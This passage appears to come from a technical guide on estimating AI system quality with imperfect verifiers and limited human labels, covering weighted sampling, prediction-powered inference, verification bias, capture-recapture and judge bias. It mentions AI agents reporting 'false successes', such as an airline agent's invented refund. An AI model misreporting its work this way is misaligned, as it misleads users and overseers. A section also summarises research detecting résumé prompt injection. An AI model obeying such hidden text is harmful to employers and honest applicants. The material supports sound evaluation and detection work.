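Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed them whether or not the AI was right, as annotators have done in other studies. The AI was wrong on 40% of these sentences, so most of the benefit disappeared. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, prevented over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, which was 64.9%. That version had about twice as much text as any other, so workers may have ignored it.

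The researchers repeated the evidence-only version with more workers to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The comparison with 89.3% is not entirely fair to the unassisted workers, because people from all the earlier rounds could take part and some had more practice by then.

Practice seems to have mattered. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing with unassisted workers reached 90.3% accuracy, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, now made workers significantly less accurate than giving them no help. In this study, having better raters improved accuracy about as much as the best assistant did. A team that adopts an assistant for new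 raters should therefore test it again once those raters have experience.

### Finding failures among agent runs

Routing can also use a detector built to find one kind of failure. Advani trained a small classifier to find false successes, such as the airline agent's invented refund. It scores each run using the frequencies of words and word pairs, which takes about a millisecond, compared with about four seconds for a language-model judge. People would then read the highest-scoring runs.

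| Share of runs that people read | False successes found with the classifier | False successes found with the best judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

These figures exaggerate the difference, because the classifier and the judge faced different mixes of runs. When each flagged 10% of runs, 50% of the classifier's flags and 58% of the judge's were correct. Together with the catch rates, this implies that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge flagging 10% of the runs in the judge's test could have caught only 22% of the false successes.

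If 7% of runs were false successes, as in the classifier's data, the same judge would catch about 16% of them by flagging 10% of runs. People reading 100 of 1,000 runs would then find about 50 of the 70 false successes using the classifier and about 11 using the judge. The judge's apparent advantage in precision was due to its test set.

The classifier may do worse in practice. Its catch rates imply an AUROC of about 0.9 or more, which it reached only when its training data included other runs of the same tasks. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.83. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC averaged 0.67. A simpler version of the classifier started at 0.70 in the new domain and rose to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from that domain. A team therefore has to label some outputs by hand in each new domain before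 this kind of routing reduces the amount of human labelling.

### Why routed labels give the wrong score

Teams can also use disagreement between verifiers to choose which outputs people check. Suppose a rule and a judge check 10,000 outputs. They agree on 9,000, and people would overturn 2% of those verdicts. They disagree on the other 1,000, so the team provisionally follows the rule, and people would overturn 40% of the rule's verdicts. In total, 180 + 400 = 580 verdicts, or 5.8%, are wrong.

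Checking disagreements is the best way to find verdicts that need correcting. A label there is 20 times as likely to reveal an error as a label on an output where the rule and the judge agree. But if people check only the 1,000 disagreements, they miss 180 of the 580 errors. A team that assumed the rule and the judge were right whenever they agreed would then report that 4% of the original verdicts were wrong.

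Checking some outputs of both kinds doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose people label 360 agreements and 140 disagreements, and on average overturn 7.2 of the agreements and 56 of the disagreements. Pooling the labels gives 63.2/500, or 12.6%, more than twice the true rate, because disagreements make up 28% of the labels but only 10% of the outputs.

The solution is to weight each label according to how likely the output was to be selected. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use a formula from earlier work by Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès:

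weighted score = average automatic verdict + (1/*N*) × sum of (label − verdict)/π.

Here *N* is the total number of outputs, the sum covers the outputs that people checked, and π is each output's probability of being selected for checking. An accept counts as 1 and a reject as 0, so correcting a wrong rejection raises the score and correcting a wrong acceptance lowers it. If an output has a 1 in 25 chance of being checked, its correction counts 25 times when people check it. Its average contribution is therefore the same as if people had checked everything, so the score is unbiased.

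The same weights give the share of wrong verdicts. People checked 4% of the agreements and 14% of the disagreements, so each error they found counts as 25 errors in the first group and about 7.1 in the second. The estimated total is 7.2 × 25 + 56 × 7.1, or about 580 errors, which matches the correct total.

The team has to know each output's selection probability, which means choosing outputs with a random number generator rather than asking reviewers to pick suspicious ones. Every output also needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody checked. Very low probabilities are risky too, because one error in an output with a selection probability of 0.1% would count as 1,000 errors.

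### Where the labels should go

The weights remove the bias however the team divides its labels, but the division affects the standard error. If a group contains a share *w* of all outputs and people overturn a share *e* of its verdicts, *n* random labels in that group contribute

*w*²*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*

to the variance of the estimated error rate. Adding the contributions of the two groups and taking the square root gives the standard error.

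| How the team uses 500 labels | Standard error | Errors people find |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all outputs | 1.05 points | 29 |
| 450 agreements, 50 disagreements | 0.91 points | 29 |
| 360 agreements, 140 disagreements | 0.78 points | 63 |
| 50 agreements, 450 disagreements | 1.80 points | 181 |
| 500 disagreements only | No valid estimate | 200 |

The 360–140 split gives the most precise estimate. A random sample would need about 890 labels to match it. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size is slightly more precise than a random sample because it fixes the number of disagreements in the sample. Sending most labels to the disagreements is less precise than a random sample because the rare errors among the 9,000 agreements then carry very large weights.

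An extra label in a group reduces that group's contribution to the variance by about *w*²*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*². The best split makes this reduction equal in both groups, which happens when *n* is proportional to *w*√[*e*(1 − *e*)]. This product is 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126 for the agreements and 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049 for the disagreements, so 72% of the labels should go to the agreements.

The quantity *e*(1 − *e*) is largest when people overturn half the verdicts, and zero when they overturn all or none of them. A group in which every verdict is wrong needs few labels, because the first few make the rest predictable. More labels should therefore go where it is hard to predict whether people will overturn a verdict, which isn't always where the verifier makes the most mistakes.

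A team that can collect more labels can both correct verdicts and estimate a score. Suppose people check all 1,000 disagreements and a random 500 of the agreements. The estimate counts each error found in the disagreements once and each error found in the agreements 18 times, because each checked agreement represents 18. Its standard error is slightly below 0.6 points, about the same as for 1,500 random labels. But people correct about 410 verdicts this way, while 1,500 random labels would reveal only 87 errors.

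### Stratified PPI

A team can also apply PPI++ to each group of outputs separately. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides outputs into groups in advance, estimates a score for each, and averages the scores in proportion to group size. Each group has its own λ, which sets how much the estimate relies on the automatic verdicts. An automatic rater may be reliable on questions with one clear answer and nearly useless on open-ended ones, so a single λ would rely on it too little for the first kind or too much for the second.

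The researchers usually formed ten groups by the automatic rater's score, so the method needed no other information about the outputs. They used the rater's confidence to guess how unpredictable the labels in each group would be. If the guess is poor, people label too many outputs in some groups and too few in others, which makes the interval wider but still valid in large samples.

On Seahorse, a set of human-rated summaries, 300 labels used this way gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 600 random labels without the automatic rater. On a question-answering dataset, PPI++ made the interval about 20% narrower than human labels alone, and stratification increased this to as much as 30%. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, making the interval 30% narrower with human labels alone would take about twice as many labels.

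### Selecting individual outputs

Active sampling gives each output its own selection probability, without dividing outputs into groups. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between the automatic score and the human label, up to a maximum of 1. If the automatic score is an accurate probability *g* that people will call the output good, the expected squared difference is *g*(1 − *g*), so people should check an output with *g* = 0.5 about five times as often as one with *g* = 0.99.

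They also work out how many labels to buy when automatic verdicts cost money too. In the simplest version, the team labels every output with the same probability. If *e* is the share of wrong verdicts, θ is the share of good outputs, and a verdict costs *c* times as much as a label, the best labelling rate is

√[*c* × *e* / (θ(1 − θ) − *e*)].

Suppose 80% of outputs are good and an answer checker gives wrong verdicts on 11.4% of them all. The best labelling rate is then 16% if a label costs 100 times as much as a verdict, and 5% if it costs 1,000 times as much. The formula applies only when the checker's error rate *e* is sufficiently far below θ(1 − θ), which is 16% here. Otherwise, the best policy is to have people label everything without using the checker. If 95% of the outputs were good, that limit would fall to just under 5%. A checker that fails this test can still be of some use if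 λ is tuned or its verdicts are converted into accurate probabilities.

On Chatbot Arena data, the researchers estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. Active sampling reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget required when using the expensive rater alone. It needed about 50% on a version of the data restricted to the most and least certain comparisons. In both cases, the expensive rater was a panel of Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, not people. The cheap rater was also a language model, so those verdicts may have been easier for it to predict than human votes.

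On the full dataset, active sampling was only slightly better than giving every output the same chance of being labelled, so most of the saving came from combining cheap and expensive ratings. Active sampling had a clearer advantage on the restricted dataset, where some comparisons were known to be much harder than others. The results also depend on the team being able to learn the necessary settings from comparisons of other models. The improvement was smaller when the team had to use its first 200 labels to learn them.

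### Using several verifiers with different costs

A team may have a cheap judge that it can run on every output and an expensive one that is more accurate. It can use both by correcting the estimate in stages. Suppose the cheap judge scores 50,000 outputs, the expensive judge also scores 2,000 of them, and people label 250 of those 2,000. The estimate starts with the cheap judge's average score on all 50,000. The team then adds the average of the expensive judge's score minus the cheap judge's on the 2,000, and the average of the human label minus the expensive judge's score on the 250.

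*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea. Its method, MultiPPI, estimates how strongly the verifiers' scores correlate with the labels and with each other, then calculates how many outputs each combination of verifiers should score within the budget. In tests with 250 labels on three tasks, MultiPPI had lower error than any fixed choice of verifiers at every budget tested.

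On Chatbot Arena, the best fixed choice was Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when the budget was small, and Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro together when it was large. Pro alone was never the best choice, since its verdicts cost more than Flash's and correlated no better with human votes. In a second test, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical solutions after writing 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made its verdicts correlate better with the labels but did not generally make them less biased. The correction removes the bias anyway, so whether the extra reasoning is worth its cost depends on the correlation.

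MultiPPI sets how many outputs each combination of verifiers will score, but not which outputs. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) chooses the verifiers for each output individually. It uses easily measured features, such as document length, to predict how wrong each verifier is likely to be. It then selects the cheap verifier, the expensive one or both, and sets the probability that a person will check the output.

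### Reported savings side by side

Savings from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the verifiers, the data and the prices. Brawand and colleagues compared the methods on the same 47 combinations of dataset, cost and budget. The table shows how much narrower each method's average interval was than one from human labels on randomly chosen outputs at the same total cost. The right-hand column converts this into the approximate share of the budget a team would save for the same precision.

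| Method | Interval narrower by | Rough budget saving |
|---|---|---|
| PPI, cheap verifier | −5.3% | −11% |
| PPI, expensive verifier | 4.6% | 9% |
| PPI++, expensive verifier | 8.0% | 15% |
| Stratified PPI, expensive verifier | 10.8% | 20% |
| Active sampling, expensive verifier | 12.8% | 24% |
| Active sampling with tuned weights, expensive verifier | 14.9% | 28% |
| Active sampling, choice of both verifiers | 20.2% | 36% |

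Each refinement helps on average, but these savings are well below the headline figures of one half or more. They also don't account for the fully labelled dataset that the active methods with learned weights need beforehand. If a team evaluates a system only once, labelling that dataset could easily take more work than the method saves. A team that monitors the same system every month could spread that work over many evaluations.

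Only one of the four datasets involved checking AI outputs, which were hospital summaries a model wrote from laboratory records. The researchers created its wrong cases by altering the records, so its labels did not come from people. The other three were a simulation, a census dataset and a bank's marketing records, and their "verifiers" were ordinary statistical classifiers. The ranking of the methods is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

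Being able to choose between verifiers also helps less when one of them is nearly always more cost-effective. In a closer test on the bank data, the method used the cheap verifier alone for 90% to 94% of cases, and its intervals were only 1.7% narrower than those of the best single-verifier version.

### When a random sample does as well

Targeted sampling depends on knowing which verdicts are hard to predict. In the example with the rule and the judge, suppose people actually overturn 5% of the agreements and 13% of the disagreements. The overall error rate would still be 5.8%, but the best split of 500 labels would have a standard error of 1.03 points, compared with 1.05 for a random sample. A team that expected overturn rates of 2% and 40% and used the 360–140 split would have a standard error of 1.07 points, slightly worse than if it had sampled at random.

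In simulations by Fisch and colleagues, stratified PPI had no advantage over PPI++ when the automatic rater was equally good in both groups. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that active sampling had only a small advantage over a fixed labelling rate on a question-answering dataset with human labels. An ideal version that used the automatic rater's actual errors often did much better. Those errors did vary from one output to another, but the rater's confidence didn't predict them well enough.

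*Metric Match* selects outputs to estimate how well a judge's scores agree with people's. It draws 20 random sets of outputs and measures the judge's agreement with several other models on each. People then label the set where this agreement is closest to the agreement across all the outputs. Across 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same average error.

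In individual trials, however, the method was closer to the truth than random selection only 53.8% of the time. It was closer in 57% to 64% of trials with five labels, depending on the measure of agreement, but in only 47% to 53% with 50 labels, which is no better than chance. The method is therefore most useful when experts can label only a handful of outputs, and a team that can label 50 loses little by choosing them at random.

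Labels from a random sample are also easier to reuse. If the team later wants to compare results by language or type of task, a random sample represents each in proportion to its share of the outputs. A sample aimed at one verifier's uncertain verdicts can be weighted to answer the same questions, but it may contain very few labels from the outputs that turn out to matter, and the team has to keep the selection probabilities with the data for as long as anyone uses it.

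## Estimating the failures that no detector flagged

Teams that use a detector often have people read only the outputs it flags. This measures how often a flag is correct, but not what share of the bad outputs the detector catches. Suppose a detector flags 67 of 1,000 outputs and people confirm that 18 of the 67 are bad. The detector caught 90% of the bad outputs if the other 933 include two more, but only 9% if they include 182 more. Reading the flagged outputs more carefully can't show which is true, because the difference is in outputs that nobody has read.

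### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the more reliable examination that could confirm it. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some of them then have a biopsy.

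| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three-quarters of the people with an abnormal scan had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with a normal one. The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that cancer is as common among everyone with a given scan result as among those with that result who had a biopsy. This gives 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan caught 67 of 117, or 57%. The same correction lowers the false reject rate from 42% to 9%. It is equivalent to dividing each label by its chance of selection, as a team does with routed outputs, so each cancer found after a normal scan counts as ten.

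The correction fails if doctors decide which people with normal results to biopsy based on an existing suspicion of cancer. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore relays the advice to examine a random share of the people who test negative. In the prostate cancer study it analyses, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests, and only one had a biopsy, because software had detected a lesion. The formula would apply his result to the other 220, so it would estimate that either none or all of them had a missed cancer.

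The same gap appears when language models screen documents. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, had one researcher, a team of assistants and two language models each screen 1,131 abstracts. The researcher read a full paper only if at least one of the four had kept it. Each of the four kept between 77% and 83% of the 316 papers that proved eligible. But nobody read the full text of the 209 papers that all four had rejected, so the true rates may be lower. A later model run kept 13 of those 209, and two of the 13 could not be ruled out from their abstracts alone.

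### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers face this problem when a court orders one side to hand over its relevant emails. Search terms or a model discard most of the emails, and lawyers then check the discarded pile, called the null set, by reading a random sample of it. They call this elusion testing, and the relevant share of the sample is the elusion rate.

In a US patent case in 2023, the company Deal Genius read 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The court's special master, Favro, estimated in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* that about 530 relevant documents remained in the pile of some 660,000. The company had handed over only 54 in that round of searching. A very low elusion rate can therefore occur with a low catch rate if the pile is large enough. The order mentions 2% as an example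 of a benchmark that the parties might agree on, but in this pile that would mean missing about 13,000 relevant documents.

A further search term found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. This is weak evidence against the elusion test, though Favro took it as a reason to doubt the test. The sample covered about 0.4% of the pile, so there was an 89% chance that it would contain none of the 28. Finding two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 is compatible with anything from about 70 to 2,000 in the whole pile, and the 28 could easily be among them. The order to search further was still reasonable, since checking the next 18 unique documents would take little work.

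The same kind of sample is more informative when the search has already found a lot. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, an ACEDS guide for legal reviewers, gives an example in which a sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains three relevant ones. This suggests that there are between 60 and 810 relevant documents among all those discarded. The reviewers have already found about 4,000, so they have caught between 83% and 99% of the relevant documents.

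### No failures in a sample of 100

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for text that job applicants hide in their résumés to influence automated screening, such as skills listed in white text on a white page. Their detectors check a model's inputs rather than its outputs, but the labelling problem is the same. One detector uses rules to find text that is too small or faint to see, then asks GPT-5 whether that text is a deliberate manipulation. The other uses GPT-5 to compare page images with the text extracted from the file. Both detectors gave a verdict on 62,029 résumés, and people then checked some from each verdict group.

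| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by people | Confirmed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
| Image detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | Unknown |

The detectors found about 720 manipulated résumés between them. How many they missed depends on the last row. If a share *q* of the unflagged résumés were manipulated, the chance that a random sample of *n* would contain none is

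(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 3% and *n* = 100, (1 − *q*)ⁿ is 4.8%. A miss rate of 3% would therefore produce a clean sample about one time in 20, which makes 3% the usual 95% upper limit. In general, the limit is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *q*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*nq*) and e⁻³ is about 5%. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody had a particular side effect.

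Three percent of 61,151 is about 1,800 résumés. If the detectors missed that many failures, they caught about 720 of 2,520, or 29%. The clean sample is consistent with almost any higher catch rate, and it doesn't make one as low as 29% likely. If the detectors had missed 400 failures, for a catch rate of 64%, a sample of 100 would still be clean about half the time.

Few unflagged résumés are manipulated, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but the missed cases could still outnumber the ones found by more than two to one. The researchers also say that their estimate that about 1% of résumés are manipulated is a lower bound. For the résumés in the table, the sample is consistent with a rate of up to about 4%.

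The unflagged résumés were also harder to review, because reviewers had to compare the whole extracted text with the page instead of checking a passage that the detector had highlighted. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test's rates of false positives and false negatives both look lower than they are if positive results get a better reference examination than negative ones. If reviewers noticed only 80% of the hidden text in unflagged résumés, the upper limit on missed cases would rise from about 1,800 to nearly 2,300.

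Unread cases can also distort later tests. The team compared three existing detectors on 100 résumés that both of its own detectors had flagged and that were confirmed to contain hidden text, plus 9,900 that neither had flagged. If an existing detector found hidden text that both of the team's detectors had missed, that correct detection would count as a false alarm.

### How many clean outputs people have to read

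The rule of three also gives the sample size. To support the claim that at most a share *q* of the unflagged outputs are bad, people have to read about 3/*q* of them and find no bad ones. To turn this into a minimum catch rate *c*, let *F* be the number of bad outputs found and *U* the number of unflagged outputs. The detectors can have missed at most *F*(1 − *c*)/*c*, so people have to read about

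*n* = 3*Uc* / [*F*(1 − *c*)].

For the résumés, *U* is 61,151 and *F* is about 724.

| Catch rate is at least | Missed cases allowed | Unflagged résumés to read, all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 724 | 250 |
| 80% | 181 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 80 | 2,300 |
| 95% | 38 | 4,800 |

Rare failures require more annotation, because the sample has to grow with the number of unflagged outputs per failure found. A team should also plan for the sample to contain bad outputs. If it contains one, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7. Even if the detectors had missed only 13 résumés, a sample of 2,300 would include at least one of them 39% of the time. With one in the sample, the result would support a catch rate of at least 85% instead of 90%.

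In *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in the software that runs AI models, language models screened 7,509 bug reports and security records for one kind of fault and excluded 6,729. Two people then read 600 random exclusions without seeing the models' decisions. The first 200 contained no misses. From those alone, the researchers could have concluded only that the models caught at least 72% of the relevant reports. The other 400 contained four misses, which suggests about 45 among all the exclusions. People had confirmed 264 relevant reports among those the models kept, so the models caught about 85% of the relevant reports, with a 95% interval from 70% to 95%.

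The researchers had set themselves a weaker test, to show that at least 95% of the exclusions were correct, and would have passed it with up to 21 misses in the sample. But 21 misses would imply about 236 misses overall and a catch rate of 53%. A target for the catch rate is safer, since the share of correct exclusions can be high simply because relevant reports are rare.

Labelling mistakes also matter more in such a sample. Each miss in *TensorBound* stands for about 11 records. The two reviewers initially disagreed on eight of the 600 and finally agreed on four misses, so settling a few of those disagreements differently would have changed the estimate a lot.

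### Estimating misses from the overlap

Two detectors can be used to estimate how many failures both missed, without reading any unflagged outputs. Ecologists use a similar method when they catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami et al., 2026).

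The image detector found about 558 manipulated résumés, and the rule-based detector also found 517 of them, or 93%. If the rule-based detector is equally good at finding the ones that the image detector missed, the 166 it found alone are 93% of those, and about 13 remain. In general,

missed by both = (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both,

which here is 166 × 41 / 517, or 13. The catch rate of the two detectors together would then be 98%.

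This estimate is valid only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. If there were another 1,000 résumés with hidden text that neither detector could recognise, the other three numbers would be the same and the formula would still give 13. Both detectors relied on GPT-5 to decide whether hidden text was deliberate, so they may well have missed some of the same cases. In Kohli's panel of nine language-model judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

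False flags instead raise the estimate, because the formula counts each one as a case that the other detector missed. If the team had used the raw counts of 276 and 85 instead of the confirmed cases, it would have estimated 45 misses. Ecologists have the same problem when a misread genetic sample adds a record of an animal that doesn't exist and so can't be recaptured. Takamatsu and colleagues used text searches to estimate the number of links between the files of a computer-checked proof, and the compiled files gave the true number. About 18% of one search's matches were false, and its estimate was 1.22 times the true number.

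People should therefore confirm the flags before using the formula. Even then, they should treat the result as an optimistic estimate if the detectors work in similar ways. In the data from Figalová and colleagues, the two human screenings had 212 eligible papers in common, and each kept some that the other missed (50 and 48). The formula implies that both missed about 11 more. The language models found six such papers, but nobody read the papers that every screening had rejected, so it is unknown whether there were five more.

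### Planting known failures

A team can also measure the catch rate by planting faults that make good outputs definitely bad, then counting how many the detectors flag. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) did this with records of AI agents performing clinical tasks. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the planted faults, and a majority vote of language-model judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, close to the 96% expected if their errors were independent.

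The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the planted faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the researchers had removed a required laboratory check. A high average can therefore hide a kind of fault that the detector never catches. The same weakness affected real runs, as the rule-based checker then flagged nine of 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. In those nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify this.

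Planted failures, like the rewritten answers used to test an answer checker, include only the kinds of failure that someone thought of, and the team chooses their proportions. A random sample of unflagged outputs can reveal unexpected kinds.

### Choosing between more catches and fewer false alarms

Most of the bad citations in *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues' test of citation verifiers, are also planted, for example by swapping authors between two real papers. The researchers therefore know each verifier's catch rate and false reject rate. The table applies some of their figures to 10,000 citations at a base rate of 2%. The DOI lookup only checks whether a citation's digital identifier exists.

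| Verifier | Bad citations caught (of 200) | Good citations flagged (of 9,800) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 181 | 1,509 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 183 | 1,578 | 10% |
| DOI lookup | 44 | 421 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 182 | 6,880 | 3% |

Kim and colleagues advise conferences with few reviewers and few bad citations to choose a verifier that raises few false alarms, as long as it still catches a useful share of the bad citations. The DOI lookup raises the fewest false alarms in the table, but it catches so few bad citations that only 9% of its flags are right.

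They recommend a high catch rate in three other situations: when bad citations are common, when a missed fabrication would do far more harm than an extra flag, and when people will check every flag anyway. An author checking a draft before submission might accept many false alarms, because checking each one takes a minute and nobody is accused of anything.

Switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 4.7 catches 86 more bad citations but flags 1,019 more good ones, or about 12 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Switching from Opus to DeepSeek-V3.2 catches one more bad citation and flags another 5,371 good ones. The researchers suggest DeepSeek-V3.2 as an option for users who want a high catch rate, but their latest results don't support this, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches slightly more with less than a quarter of the false alarms. The suggestion makes more sense given their earlier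 results from May 2026, when Sonnet caught only 78% of bad citations.

The base rate behind these figures is uncertain, partly because of verification bias. The company GPTZero audited 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and found fabricated citations in 53, but that count leaves out any its audit missed. If 5% of citations were bad instead of 2%, a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right. A conference could estimate its own rate by having people verify 500 random citations, flagged or not. The sample would include about ten bad citations at a base rate of 2% and about 25 at 5%.

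## Comparing two systems with an imperfect verifier

An imperfect verifier can report a difference between two systems that are equally good. Suppose systems A and B each answer 70% of questions correctly, and an answer checker accepts 2% of the wrong answers from either one. System A writes its answers in the form the checker expects, so the checker rejects only 5% of its correct answers. System B often writes fractions where the reference has decimals, and the checker rejects 15% of its correct answers. The scores are then

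A: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 67.1%

B: 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 60.1%.

System A appears to lead by seven points, and more questions would only make the false lead look more certain.

Something similar happened on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. A user, ChuckMcSneed, pointed out that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored far lower in mathematics than its base model (*Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*). The leaderboard's staff replied that the model didn't introduce its final answers with the expected phrase, so the checker gave it no credit even for correct ones. Hugging Face later rescored all 3,751 models with a better checker (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025).

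If the verifier has the same two error rates on both systems, it shrinks the gap but doesn't invent one:

measured gap = J × true gap.

With a J of 0.85, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to a measured lead of 8.5 but does not reverse, which is why a stricter judge may leave a ranking unchanged. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names language models recognise, GPT-5.1 gave every group of names a lower score than two other judges did, but all three put the groups in the same order.

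A verifier can rank two systems correctly and still misjudge the size of the gap between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) had a judge and one person rate 20 pairs of programs. Each pair contained code recovered from compiled software and a version that a language model had tidied up. Both raters preferred the tidied version almost every time, but the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the person's. Nearly all of the disagreement was about the untidied code. With only one human rater, it is unclear whose ratings were wrong.

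A highly accurate judge can also produce a false gap between two systems. The 60 judge designs in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) were right 96.5% of the time on average, but more detailed prompts made them stricter. A judge with that accuracy on both systems could misstate the gap by seven percentage points if all its errors raised one system's score and lowered the other's.

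### Reusing error rates from another system

Since labels are expensive, a team may want to measure the verifier's error rates on system A and reuse them for system B in the Rogan–Gladen correction. This divides the measured gap by A's J. In the example, A's J is 0.93, so the correction correctly gives 70% for A but gives 62.5% for B, and A's false lead grows from 7.0 to 7.5 points.

Dividing by J magnifies any difference in acceptance, including one that has nothing to do with quality. If the verifier's false accept rate is higher on B by Δ*a* and its false reject rate is higher by Δ*r*, the bias in B's corrected score is

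[(1 − θ)Δ*a* − θΔ*r*] / J,

where θ is the share of B's outputs that are good. In the example, the part in brackets is −7 points. The table shows what happens to the same seven points when the verifier is worse.

| J measured on system A | False lead after correction |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | 7.5 points |
| 0.60 | 11.7 points |
| 0.30 | 23.3 points |
| 0.10 | 70 points |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives this bias and shows that switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid it. If a team has labels for A alone, PPI++ gives an unbiased score for B only if the team sets the weight λ to 1/J, which makes the method identical to Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ is safer only when the team has labels for both systems.

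Fiedler also simulated comparisons in which one model was truly five points better. In one series, J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. When J differed by the full 0.3, the shared correction's estimate was further from the true gap than the raw verdicts' estimate, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. In another series, J differed by only 0.05, but the shared correction's intervals still missed the true gap too often, even when J was moderate. PPI++ with separate labels for each model performed well in both series.

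### A confident result with the wrong sign

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Judges assessed whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, led to the correct option. The labels came from the answer key, so the true accuracy gap was known. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample. The table shows Gemma 3's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

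| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for both | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels for both | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 1% of Qwen's. This produced a raw gap of −12.7 points, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 nearly tripled it. Using a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also wrongly put Gemma 3 behind, by 21.8 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

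Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because the judges assessed the reasoning while the answer key recorded only the final choice. A correct choice after poor reasoning therefore counted as a false reject. But a team that wanted to know which model answered more questions correctly would still have picked the wrong one.

PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. J was only 0.09 for Gemma 3, so PPI++ gave the judge little weight and relied mostly on the labelled questions. Gemma 3's lead was probably larger on those questions than on the rest. Rogan–Gladen with separate labels removed the confident error, but its interval was more than 100 points wide even though it used twice as many labels as the other corrections.

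### When sharing labels is defensible

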